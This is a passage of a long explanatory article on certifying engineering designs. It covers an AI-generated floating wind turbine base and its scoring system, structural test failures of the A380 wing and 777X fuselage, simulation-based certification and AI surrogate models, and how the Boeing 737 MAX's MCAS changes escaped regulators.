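- The society has to approve the detailed design, and surveyors have to inspect the fabrication.
- The base needs tests in a wave basin, because the simulator doesn't fully resolve breaking waves and their impact on the hull.
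- Final classification or type approval comes after that, along with procedures for installing the base at sea.

The next step alone can take about two years, as it did for a competitor's design. The same society gave Dongfang Electric's floating base for a 17-megawatt turbine approval in principle in September 2024, but did not confirm that the detailed design met its rules until the summer of 2026, according to Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026). In between, the engineers reworked the design several times around the turbine's actual loads. The later review also covered the power cable, machinery, fire protection and life-saving equipment. Other societies also have intermediate stages. In October 2026, DNV certified the "basic design" of a concrete floating base for the Buchan project in Scotland, according to Offshore Engineer's *DNV Certifies Buchan Floating Offshore Wind Foundation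 Design* (2026).

TuQiang is much further along. It went through many scale-model tests, and construction began in May 2026. At its site, a 23-metre wave is expected once in 50 years, and winds can exceed 77 metres per second. The plan was to finish it by the end of 2026 and run it at sea for at least six months, according to Seetao's *The world's largest anti typhoon floating unit "Tuqiang" has been launched* (2025). Yu and colleagues accept that their own design needs the same kind of full-scale trial before anyone can claim it would survive a typhoon.

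### Does the score predict a regulator's judgement?

The Automated Reviewer combines five sub-scores:

| Sub-score | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Steel per megawatt | 30% |
| Cost per kilowatt | 25% |
| Capacity | 15% |
| Ease of construction | 15% |
| Fatigue life | 15% |

Steel and cost make up 55% of the score, but a classification society has no reason to reject a safe base for being expensive. Fatigue life is the only part of the score that directly concerns whether the structure will break. The system checks strength, stability and tilt as limits outside the score. The society asked largely about matters like these.

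The threshold of 85 is also oddly high for predicting approval. The team set it at the 90th percentile of reference projects that had already passed a regulatory review, so about nine in ten approved projects scored lower. Designs that reach 85 are therefore unusually good on these five measures, which are mainly economic. A regulator's pass mark would be near the bottom of the approved projects' scores, and finding it would also require rejected designs, but the paper doesn't describe any.

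To compare the score with professional judgement, the team scored the same reference fleet of 11 floating wind projects again using DNV's published rules. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If this figure comes from 11 projects, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the agreement is probably real but could be weak. The team produced both sets of scores itself, without a regulator scoring any of the projects, so a misreading of the rules could affect both.

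The paper also reports "high agreement" for 89% of projects, meaning that both scores were at least 60 and differed by no more than 15 points. But 89% doesn't match any whole number of projects out of 11, since nine would be 82% and ten would be 91%. The team may have counted sub-scores, since 11 projects with five sub-scores each make 55, and 49 of 55 is 89%. It may also have left out two projects (8 of 9 is 89%) or included more, as the paper sometimes refers to "more than 11" projects. If the figure is based on 55 sub-scores, they contain much less information than 55 separate projects would. The definition of high agreement is also loose, since a project with scores of 86 and 71 would qualify even though only one score clears the threshold.

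The team submitted only its highest-scoring design, which made the society's approval a weaker test than it could have been. According to a formula in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), after k independent cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). For a single case, this limit is 95%, so the society could have approved this design even if it would reject most designs that score above 85. As with Quilter's boards, lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

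The single case doesn't clearly show that the score works either. The Automated Reviewer had already rated the original version ready for certification, but the design changed during the review.

A better test would be to send the society designs with low, medium and high scores without revealing the scores. That would be expensive, but a cheaper version could use old applications. Societies that review dozens of concepts a year must have records of how many questions and conditions each one received. If the score is useful, designs with high scores should have received fewer.

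### Optimising thousands of designs against one score

The Automated Reviewer takes two to five minutes per design because it runs no simulations of its own. It converts numbers from other programs into points. Yu and colleagues see this as the way to explore thousands of designs quickly, but any error in those numbers matters more when a search covers so many designs.

For example, suppose 1,000 designs all have a true fatigue life of 100 years, and the simulator's estimates scatter around this with a standard deviation of 10 years. On average, the highest estimate will be about 132 years. The design that received it is no better than the others; the simulator just overestimated its life the most. With only ten designs, the highest estimate would average about 115 years. The more designs the system tries, the more the highest estimate overstates that design's true life.

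Searching also finds the trade between sub-scores that raises the total most. If cost is calculated from steel, a lighter design scores higher on both steel and cost. Ten more points on each would add 5.5 points to the total, enough to offset a 36-point drop in the fatigue score, say from 96 to 60. The design would still have to meet the fatigue limit, but it would use less steel and lose much of its margin above that limit.

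Effects missing from the simulation are probably the biggest danger. Suppose a thick plate near the waterline protects the hull from breaking waves. If the simulator underestimates those impacts, the plate seems thicker than necessary, and an optimiser that minimises weight will make it thinner. A human designer might keep the plate out of habit, or because an earlier hull cracked there. Similarly, The AI Engineer handles fabrication limits only approximately, through instructions to the language model, so the search may favour joints that a welder can't reach.

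Conventional safety margins help a lot here. Fatigue damage in welded steel grows roughly with the cube of the stress, so the required factor of three on fatigue life would cover stresses up to about 44% higher than calculated. But an optimiser that pushes every part towards its limit leaves little strength beyond the required margin, while designs made by hand often have some unplanned spare strength.

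It also helps to keep one good check out of the search. A company could run the final design through a different simulator, or test a model in a wave basin, and not feed the results back into the score. The classification society's review was a similar check for The AI Engineer. If the team adjusted the score after each review until its designs passed, the society's later approvals would be weaker evidence.

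### Solvers, records and a responsible person

Yu and colleagues give three main answers to worries about trusting such a system. The first is that physics programs judge every design, the same safeguard as in AI agents for chips. However, the team used Zwind both to evaluate the design during the search and to compare it with TuQiang, so an error in Zwind's wave model would affect both. When a calculation won't settle, one of the system's automatic repairs is to relax the solver's tolerance, which means accepting a less exact answer. Engineers do this too, and it's often harmless, but a person should decide whether the result is still good enough to use.

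Their second answer is the audit trail. The system keeps its logs and the input files for every calculation, along with digital fingerprints that reveal any later change. When the society asked about a number, the team could trace it to the step that produced it, which made replies much faster. This is an advantage over a design whose reasoning is scattered across 200 people's emails. But a calculation can be fully recorded and still not include the right waves.

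Records also don't make the system repeatable, because the language model may choose different steps on another run. For regulatory submissions, the team therefore recommends running the whole search several times and freezing the tool versions.

The third answer is to keep the human submitter accountable. The system can pause between stages so that an engineer can inspect the work, change priorities or fix part of the design. In the US, pauses like these would help an engineer show responsible charge. But they are optional in The AI Engineer, and a team that wants speed may skip them. The project's protocol was stricter about disclosure and included withdrawing the application if the certificate would have obscured the AI's role.

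### A separate rule for each piece of work

Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, argues that whether AI can be trusted in engineering is too broad a question, because a single project contains very different kinds of work. In a framework from October 2026, Tan divides a project into units and sets separately for each how AI takes part and how the result is accepted. The last column below shows one way to apply this framework to the floating base.

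| How the result is accepted | When this is suitable | Possible use for the floating base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed program checks every AI output | Someone has approved a precise version of the requirement, and there is good evidence that the checker works | Dimensions and watertightness of the 3D model |
| A score with a known error rate accepts or rejects AI outputs | The task recurs, and experts have judged enough examples | None yet |
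| A named person decides, with AI drafting or advising | The decision needs judgement, or the rules require a person | Approving the specification; choosing a design to submit |
| An established tool does the work without AI | The tool is already good enough | Stress and motion calculations |
| People do the work without AI | AI can't help or isn't allowed | Surveying the welds |

The Automated Reviewer is meant to do the job in the second row, but it can't under Tan's rules because its error rate is unknown and the society has judged only one of its designs. In such cases the framework leaves the decision to an authorised person. The score could still help that person decide which designs to examine more closely.

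Tan tried the framework on part of an aircraft wing, a tapered aluminium spar 2.4 metres long, and divided the analysis into 17 units. In one unit, AI produced the geometry, which had to pass a fixed program's checks. In six, conventional software did the meshing and stress calculations without AI. In the other ten, a person made the decision or approved an AI draft.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry, without access to the checker or the engineer's version. The checker measured the resulting shape in 23 ways, including the positions of the holes and stiffeners, and the shape passed on the first attempt. Tan had tested the checker on 32 cases, including versions of the spar with deliberate faults. If the AI had failed three times, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same checks.

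The stress results were harder to accept. Simulation software divides a part into small elements, and a stress result is trustworthy only if it hardly changes when the elements get smaller. Before the run, Tan had set a limit of 5% for this change. In the spar's flange, the highest relevant stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals when the number of elements went from about 12,000 to 47,000, a change of 26% relative to the higher figure. Both figures were below the 469 megapascals at which the aluminium starts to yield. But the stress was still rising and could rise further with smaller elements, so the system did not record a pass and referred the question to a person.

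The cause was a gap in the approved rule. Tan had excluded the clamped end of the spar, expecting unreliable stress peaks there, but the new peak was at the other end, where the load enters. Away from both ends, the stress changed only from 179.4 to 179.7 megapascals. Tan could have excluded the second end too and declared success, but let the verdict stand. A corrected rule would apply only to a later run.

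The spar example shows a useful way to handle a calculation that doesn't converge. Tan's rules, fixed in advance, left a doubtful stress value for a person to resolve, whereas the AI Engineer's automatic repairs let a search continue. But one run on one spar doesn't show that the framework makes designs safer or saves time, and Tan both wrote the rules and made the human decisions.

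## Airliner strength tests and the move towards simulation

So far, the evidence for the AI-designed wind turbine base comes only from calculations. The maker of a new airliner usually also builds a complete airframe that will never fly and bends it until it is close to breaking. In 2006 and 2019, tests like this exposed weaknesses in an Airbus and a Boeing that the calculations had missed. Manufacturers still want to rely more on simulation, partly because tests are slow and expensive. That could remove some of the most independent checks in aviation just as AI and optimisation software make it easy to produce shapes that nobody has tested.

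### Bending an airframe towards failure

Limit load is the highest load engineers expect an aircraft to meet in service, and the structure has to carry it without harmful permanent deformation. Ultimate load is normally 1.5 times limit load. The structure may deform permanently at ultimate load, but it has to carry that load for at least three seconds without failing.

For example, suppose an airliner weighs 200 tonnes, and the most violent manoeuvre it should ever face is a pull-up at 2.5 g, in which everything on board feels 2.5 times as heavy. In level flight the wings lift 200 tonnes. At limit load they lift 500 tonnes (2.5 × 200), and at ultimate load 750 tonnes (1.5 × 500). If the wings break at 725 tonnes, they fail the requirement, even though they carried 45% more than the aircraft should ever need. The margin covers uncertainties such as a weak batch of metal or an error in the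 calculated loads. The size of such margins typically comes from experience rather than a calculation of probabilities, according to EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), proposed guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency.

AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, a Seattle Times article from 2019, describes one such test. Boeing fixed a 777X in a rig inside its factory in Everett, Washington. Weighted pulleys bent the wings more than 28 feet (8.5 metres) above their resting position, about three times the greatest bend expected in normal flight. Other forces pushed the nose and tail down, and compressed air filled the cabin. Instruments across the surface measured how the structure stretched and bent. Engineers followed the data, and six observers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, watched from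 a control room.

Even a test on this scale leaves several questions unanswered. Ultimate load often deforms the airframe permanently, so engineers test a few load cases and rely on calculations for the rest. The tested airframe may also be stronger than average. To allow for this, the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) suggests raising the flight loads by 15% when a maker relies on tests alone for a metal part that has no backup. This would raise the 750 tonnes in the example to about 860. One heavy load also reveals little about the effect of thousands of lighter ones. According to EASA's *Wings* (2012), it took a separate fatigue test to reveal cracks in the A380's front wing spar.

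### The A380 wing and the 777X fuselage

The A380's wing broke in February 2006 during a static test in France. It had already carried limit load, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reported that the wing bent by more than 24 feet, then failed between the inner and outer engines at 1.45 times limit load, 3.3% short of the target of 1.5. Airbus's engineering chief, Alain Garcia, gave a range of 1.45 to 1.5, according to HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*. Airbus had presumably calculated that the wing would reach at least 1.5, since it designed the wing to pass. The company expected to make "refinements at certain points" instead of redesigning the wing, and planned to review the failure with EASA and the FAA. Both regulators certified the A380 that December.

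The 777X failed at 1.48 times limit load, or about 99% of ultimate load. Pulling the wings up and pushing the ends of the fuselage down had squeezed the keel, the bottom centreline of the fuselage, until the aluminium skin buckled and tore just behind the wing and the wheel well. The cabin then depressurised so violently that a worker in the next bay felt the ground shake. The skin also split partway up the side and a passenger door fell to the factory floor, but this damage was secondary. Boeing had to fix the weak area of the keel.

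Boeing expected the failure to have no significant effect on the design. An FAA safety engineer, speaking anonymously, told the Seattle Times that falling so little short of the target barely counted as a failure. The engineer expected Boeing to reinforce the keel and prove by analysis that the reinforcement made up the 1% shortfall. Officially, the FAA said only that it was still discussing with Boeing how the aircraft could meet the requirements.

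The anonymous engineer's view fits the FAA's guidance. Under that guidance, after a failure below ultimate load, the maker has to find the cause, and whether it needs another test depends on how well it understands the failure and how well the test data support its analysis. Boeing had measurements up to 1.48, so its corrected model would have been much better than the original. But the test ended when the keel tore, so it couldn't show whether another part would have failed between 1.48 and 1.5. Only a second test could show that directly, and it would have required another airframe.

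The wings of the original 777 broke at 1.54 times limit load in 1995, while Boeing stopped the 787 test at 1.5 without breaking the wings. So the calculations are usually close, but a maker that relied on them alone would have certified an A380 wing and a 777X keel weaker than the rules require.

### When analysis can stand in for a test

14 CFR 25.307, the US rule on proof of structure, requires an airliner maker to show that the structure is strong enough under every critical load. The maker may use analysis only if the structure is like "that for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise it has to run tests at loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to ultimate load. CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure* gives this wording as of February 2026. eCFR's *Title 14* still listed the section in July, but the FAA has proposed a wider reform of its airliner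 rules.

In practice, even "analysis" usually means analysis that somebody has checked against earlier tests. The FAA considers a computer model of a complex modern structure reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it. Its guidance, which isn't mandatory, divides structures into three categories:

| Category | Compared with structures already tested | Usual evidence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
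| New | Significantly different geometry, load paths or materials | Analysis plus new tests to limit and ultimate load | A wing rib made of branching struts |
| Similar new | Comparable design and materials | Analysis, earlier tests and some new ones | A wing with different spacing between its ribs |
| Derivative | Nearly identical, including the stress levels | Analysis backed by earlier tests | A heavier version of an aircraft with thicker parts in the same layout |

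Optimisation software tends to produce parts like the branching rib. The rib would presumably count as new whether a person or an AI system drew it, because the categories depend on the structure, not the designer. So although AI could draw the rib in an hour, the maker would still have to build one and load it. Engineers would also lose a simple check, because the FAA trusts standard formulas for structures with well-defined load paths, and it can be hard to tell where the load goes in a web of curved struts.

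Optimisation also makes the test harder to plan. In a conventional rib, two or three load cases may be clearly the worst, so testing those covers the rest fairly well. An optimiser keeps removing material wherever there is strength to spare, until perhaps 20 load cases are close to the limit, and the test can apply only a few of them.

A bigger risk is that many small changes add up to a new shape. Suppose a maker changes a part ten times, and each change raises the stress by 3%. Each version looks nearly identical to the one before, but the stress in the last is 34% higher than in the part the maker tested (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). For this reason, EASA asks makers in its guidance to investigate the cumulative effect of minor changes. AI tools that suggest small weight savings every week would make such a build-up much more likely. A simple remedy is to compare each version with the last one tested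 instead of the last one approved.

### Certification by analysis

"Certification by analysis" is the effort to replace some flight and structural tests with simulations while keeping aircraft as safe as if the maker had run every test. EASA finds the name slightly confusing because it suggests that testing would stop, but the simulations need tests to support them.

*A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery et al., 2021), written for NASA, sets out a 20-year vision for such certification. Juan Alonso, a co-author, told the magazine *Aerospace America* that for many of the situations a regulator asks about, models aren't accurate enough to replace flight tests, and that nobody knows how large their errors are. Not knowing the size of the errors may be the worse problem, because if engineers knew that a model was always within 8% of the truth, they could allow for an 8% error.

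Progress has been slow. EASA proposed its guidance on simulation for airliner structures in July 2020 and was still preparing the final version in November 2024, according to its *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024). In June 2026, Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) described certification by analysis as a long-pursued idea that had yet to materialise. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German aerospace centre DLR, describes aircraft certification as "fundamentally built upon physical testing".

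The best current example of analysis replacing tests is the certification of antenna covers on airliners. Airlines often add an antenna to the top of the fuselage, under a streamlined cover called a radome, which disturbs the air behind it and could make the aircraft shake. EASA and the FAA accept airflow simulations as evidence that a radome on an already certified aircraft doesn't cause this problem. Makers have used analysis to certify large antennas since the early 2000s, including on versions of the Airbus A330 and Boeing 737. Radomes are a good place to start replacing tests because the change is small and the rest of the aircraft has already flown for years.

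To extend the approach, Bekemeyer and colleagues have asked research teams to simulate a radome about 3 metres long on a standard NASA aircraft model, at conditions from normal cruise to the highest speed in a dive. Each team has to calculate the air pressure on the radome, the forces on the pins that hold it down and the uncertainty in both, and present the results in January 2027. The exercise leaves out bird strikes, vibration and heat, which generally matter more for an antenna than air pressure does. It also doesn't settle how confident a regulator should need to be that the pins will hold, and makers and regulators haven't yet agreed whether 99% confidence, for example, is enough.

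### How a simulation earns trust

EASA's proposed guidance describes what a maker should do before relying on a simulation, starting with checking the code. A structural simulation divides a part into small elements, and its error should shrink at a known rate as those elements get smaller. Suppose theory predicts that halving their size cuts the error to a quarter, and a simple test problem has an exact answer of a 100 millimetre bend. If the program gives 108, 102 and 100.5 millimetres as the elements are repeatedly halved, its errors are 8, 2 and 0.5 millimetres, as predicted. If it gives 108, 104 and 102, the error is only halving each time, so the code probably contains a mistake, even though every answer looks plausible. EASA doesn't approve simulation software itself, so the software's developer is responsible for this check, or the aircraft maker if the tool is in-house.

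A correct program can still solve the wrong problem, so engineers also compare its predictions with physical tests. They start with small strips of material and move up through joints and panels to whole wings, which makes it easier to find the cause of a mismatch. Boeing says it ran more than 100,000 smaller tests for the 787, in addition to the tests on complete airframes. EASA wants the predictions finished before the analysts see the test results, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit them.

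Engineers commonly accept a model if its deformations are within 5% of the test results and its stresses within 10%. On a wing that bends 8.5 metres, a 5% error is more than 40 centimetres. Suppose a model predicts that a panel will be at 95% of its strength at ultimate load. If the real stress is 10% higher, the panel will be at 104.5% and will fail at about 1.44 times limit load. A model that most engineers would call validated could therefore predict a pass for a part that fails the test by a wider margin than the A380 wing did.

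That is usually tolerable because the panel would still carry 44% more than the highest expected load. Because the 1.5 factor makes up for imperfect models, makers can't safely use the same models to argue for a smaller margin. EASA expects makers that want to reduce margins or test less to examine their uncertainties more carefully. Engineers can measure the uncertainties that come from natural variation, such as differences between batches of aluminium, but those that come from ignorance, such as an incomplete understanding of turbulence, are much harder to quantify.

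When a model's predictions disagree with test results, EASA warns against blindly adjusting the model until they match, and recommends gathering more test data to find the cause. Suppose a simulated wing bends 8% less than the real one, and an analyst fixes this by making the simulated aluminium less stiff. If the real cause was movement in the joints, the model now matches this wing for the wrong reason and will be wrong about a wing with different joints.

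The last requirement is a stated range of use. A model checked on metal wings is a poor guide to a bird strike on a composite one. For borderline cases, EASA suggests a threshold such as 80% of the maximum allowable strain, above which the maker would run extra tests. Users also need experience, because modern simulation software is "deceivingly simple to use" and inexperienced people can easily get wrong answers from it. A language model that sets up simulations could make this worse, since users would need even less knowledge to get a convincing result.

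### AI models trained on simulations

A detailed simulation can take hours, so engineers increasingly train AI models to approximate its results. They might run 5,000 simulations of different wing ribs, then train a model to predict the stress directly from the shape. The model can make each prediction in less than a second, which makes it practical to search through a million shapes.

The AI model adds its own errors to those of the simulation. Suppose an AI model that is usually within 5% of the simulation predicts that ultimate load will stress a rib to 90% of its strength. The simulation might then give 94.5%. If the real stress is 10% higher than that, the rib will reach 104% of its strength and break, even though the AI model and the simulation both predicted a pass and were within their usual tolerances.

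Developers normally check such a model on simulations that they kept out of its training, which is useful but measures only the 5%. If all 5,000 simulations leave out the same kind of buckling, the AI model will leave it out too, and still score excellently on the simulations kept out of training. Buckling is also hard to learn because it can be sudden. A panel under compression can look fine at one load and collapse at a slightly higher one, as the keel of the 777X did, and a model trained on examples from either side may smooth over the change.

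EASA wrote its guidance for conventional simulations, but expects many of the same considerations to apply to other kinds of analysis. Two of these are especially hard for AI models to meet. First, training resembles the blind adjustment that EASA warns about, because it changes a huge number of parameters, most of which have no physical meaning, until the output fits the data. Second, the range of use is harder to state. An engineer can state that a model covers aluminium ribs between 3 and 8 millimetres thick, but can't easily specify in advance which of a million odd shapes are too different from the training examples. The AI model might give an equally precise answer for all of them. As with the floating base's score, an optimiser makes this worse by favouring shapes that the model scores too highly.

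Fast AI models are still useful for narrowing down designs. A team could use one to reduce a million shapes to 50, run the full simulation on those, then build the best two and test them until they break. An error in the AI model would then mostly waste time or cause the team to miss a better shape. Errors become dangerous when a team skips the later steps because the AI model has been right so far, or presents its output to a regulator as simulation results.

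### What fewer tests would save and lose

Replacing physical tests with simulation could shorten the development of new airliners. A new airliner takes about ten years from conception to service, and certification accounts for several of those years, according to an article in Aerospace America that argues for virtual testing. The article also warns that cleaner aircraft won't arrive in time to help with the climate unless simulation replaces a significant share of physical tests. Simulation can also improve safety directly. A maker can afford to break only one airframe in one or two ways, but it can simulate thousands of combinations of speed, weight, gust and damage, including some that no test rig could reproduce. The savings are greatest for modified versions of certified aircraft, according to NASA's *Applicability of a Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty*.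 Earlier tests are also most relevant in these cases.

The main argument against replacing tests with simulation is that a simulation includes only the effects that its developers thought of or that its equations capture. Experienced teams with a lot of earlier test data still missed a weak spot in both the A380 and the 777X. Tests can miss problems too, which is why *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification through an Integrated Virtual and Physical Testing* (2026) argues that makers need both tests and simulation. It therefore seems sensible to cut tests whose results engineers can already predict well, such as repeated flights to check a familiar antenna, and to keep the full static test for new structures. Makers could spend some of the savings on testing the parts where their models' predictions are least certain.

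A gradual loss of test data would be harder to notice than a bad decision about one aircraft. The rule on proof of structure depends on experience gained from tests. If a maker skips a test because its model worked on the last three aircraft, it saves money but learns nothing new about the model. After several such decisions, engineers could be justifying AI-designed parts with 20-year-old tests of structures that people designed by hand. The records would still list the model as validated, even though no airframe had recently been tested to failure to check it.

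## The Boeing 737 MAX and approval delegated to the manufacturer

A regulator that accepts analysis instead of tests depends on the manufacturer to describe the design accurately. Boeing did not keep its description of one flight-control system on the 737 MAX up to date with the design, and the FAA certified the aircraft before key members of its own staff understood the system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The case predates AI-generated design, and people made all the mistakes, but it shows how certification fails when the reviewer knows less about the design than the designer does. AI could easily widen that gap.

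### How the FAA approves an airliner

The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. It includes special conditions for features the existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer then produces evidence for each rule, such as a calculation or a static test of the wing, and somebody makes a "finding of compliance", a formal decision that the evidence is good enough. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, the agency also inspects prototypes to confirm that they match the design, oversees flight tests and holds a final board meeting. It then issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

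A new version of an old aircraft needs only an amended type certificate, and parts the changes don't affect can stay under older rules. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Modern crew-alerting systems show pilots what has failed and help them decide what to deal with first. The FAA let Boeing leave such a system out of the MAX because Boeing argued that adding one was impractical and too expensive.

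After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on modified aircraft. But it found that the rule worked for separate changes and didn't adequately cover their cumulative effects.

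### Findings by the manufacturer's own staff

US law allows the FAA to delegate findings to qualified people outside the agency. Under Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), approved Boeing employees make these findings. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA in this work.

Regulators have good reason to delegate, because the people who know most about a new flight-control computer usually work for the company designing it, and a regulator can't employ enough specialists to check everything. The FAA insists that it has never let companies "police themselves" and that it supervises delegated work strictly. Most aviation regulators delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

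However, the FAA decides which findings to make itself based partly on the manufacturer's account of what is new and what could be dangerous.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions close to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It activated based on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one.

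In the original design, MCAS could activate only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how this changed.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2015, another asked whether the failure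 of a single sensor could set MCAS off.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. MCAS could also act again after the pilots responded, so if they barely corrected the first movement, two activations could move the stabiliser about 5 degrees, compared with 1.2 degrees under the old limit. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Hours after the approval, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

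The missing analysis mattered because Boeing relied on pilots as the backup. If pilots can correct a fault within four seconds, engineers can rate it as less serious and use fewer safeguards. The 10-second result was therefore a reason to reconsider the single sensor as well as the training. After the crashes, the NTSB (2019) concluded that the FAA's guidance itself made inadequate assumptions about how pilots respond to failures like this one.

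Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, had less power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. The pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. A reviewer who compared the two designs would probably have asked why the airliner had less protection.

The FAA initially kept the approval of two safety analyses related to MCAS, then delegated the first to Boeing in December 2016 and the second in January 2017, with corrections still to make. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. The project had produced 88 "issue papers", which the FAA uses to work through unusual features and difficult questions, but none was specifically about MCAS. The House committee quotes the international reviewers' judgement that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator,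 the surface that pilots use to pull the nose up.

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in test flights. Both claims can be true even though the information did not reach everyone who needed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which describes a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase in power but key certification engineers did not.

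| Who | What they knew | What they didn't know or didn't pass on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | MCAS was getting more power | It used one sensor and could act repeatedly, and a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond |
| At least four Boeing employees representing the FAA | The 10-second result | They did not report it to the FAA |
| FAA flight-test staff | The increase in power | The 10-second result, as far as the House committee could establish |
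| Key FAA certification engineers | Boeing's limited early description | The increase in power |
| Airline pilots | Nothing about MCAS | That it existed |

### Two crashes and a late review

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry didn't mention that they had cut the power. The next day, the same fault made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, after a sensor fault triggered MCAS four times. All 157 people on board died.

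An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped the crews, and it was supposed to be standard on every MAX. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. It planned to wait until 2020 to correct the software, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA accepted this plan. Boeing did not tell the airlines about the fault until after the first crash. The FAA held that the safety rules didn't require the alert but that, once it was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one.

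The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, between the two crashes and almost two years after it had certified the aircraft. Several of its certification engineers said they had not seen a full picture of how the system worked until then, according to The Columbian.

Even then, a draft FAA review identified gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The House committee took this as proof that the regulatory system was broken. The Joint Authorities Technical Review more cautiously made a similar point, that as aircraft systems become more complex, rules written in advance are less likely to cover every way those systems can interact, so an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

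### How much delegation was to blame

The investigators agree on most of the facts but emphasise different causes. The House committee blamed excessive delegation and commercial pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who represented the FAA, 39% of those who answered had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers kept a clock in a conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

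The committee's Republican leaders, in a statement published by AJOT, stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-evaluated. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's arrangements did not give the delegated employees enough independence. The international reviewers said that the FAA office supervising Boeing might have had too few specialists, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX.

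Delegation alone probably did not cause the failure. If the FAA had kept the final approvals, its engineers would still have read documents that Boeing had not consistently updated after the redesign. Delegation should have helped, because it put people with a duty to the FAA inside the company, close to the information. But several of them did not report important information they had. In many cases no rule required them to, and some may have feared for their careers. A duty to report and protection from pressure would have addressed this directly, whereas moving the same approvals back to the FAA would not have.

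Similar problems could arise with AI-generated designs even if nobody tries to hide anything. Suppose an AI agent changes a control system 30 times in a month, and each change passes the automated tests. The engineers send the regulator a safety analysis based on version 12, and the factory builds version 30. A tool could prevent this by comparing every new version with the one in the safety analysis and blocking approval until somebody reviews the differences. If Boeing had used a rule like that, the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would have reopened the analysis.

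### An acquittal and a dismissed case

Prosecutors charged only one person over the MAX, Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. He had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, and prosecutors accused him of misleading the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

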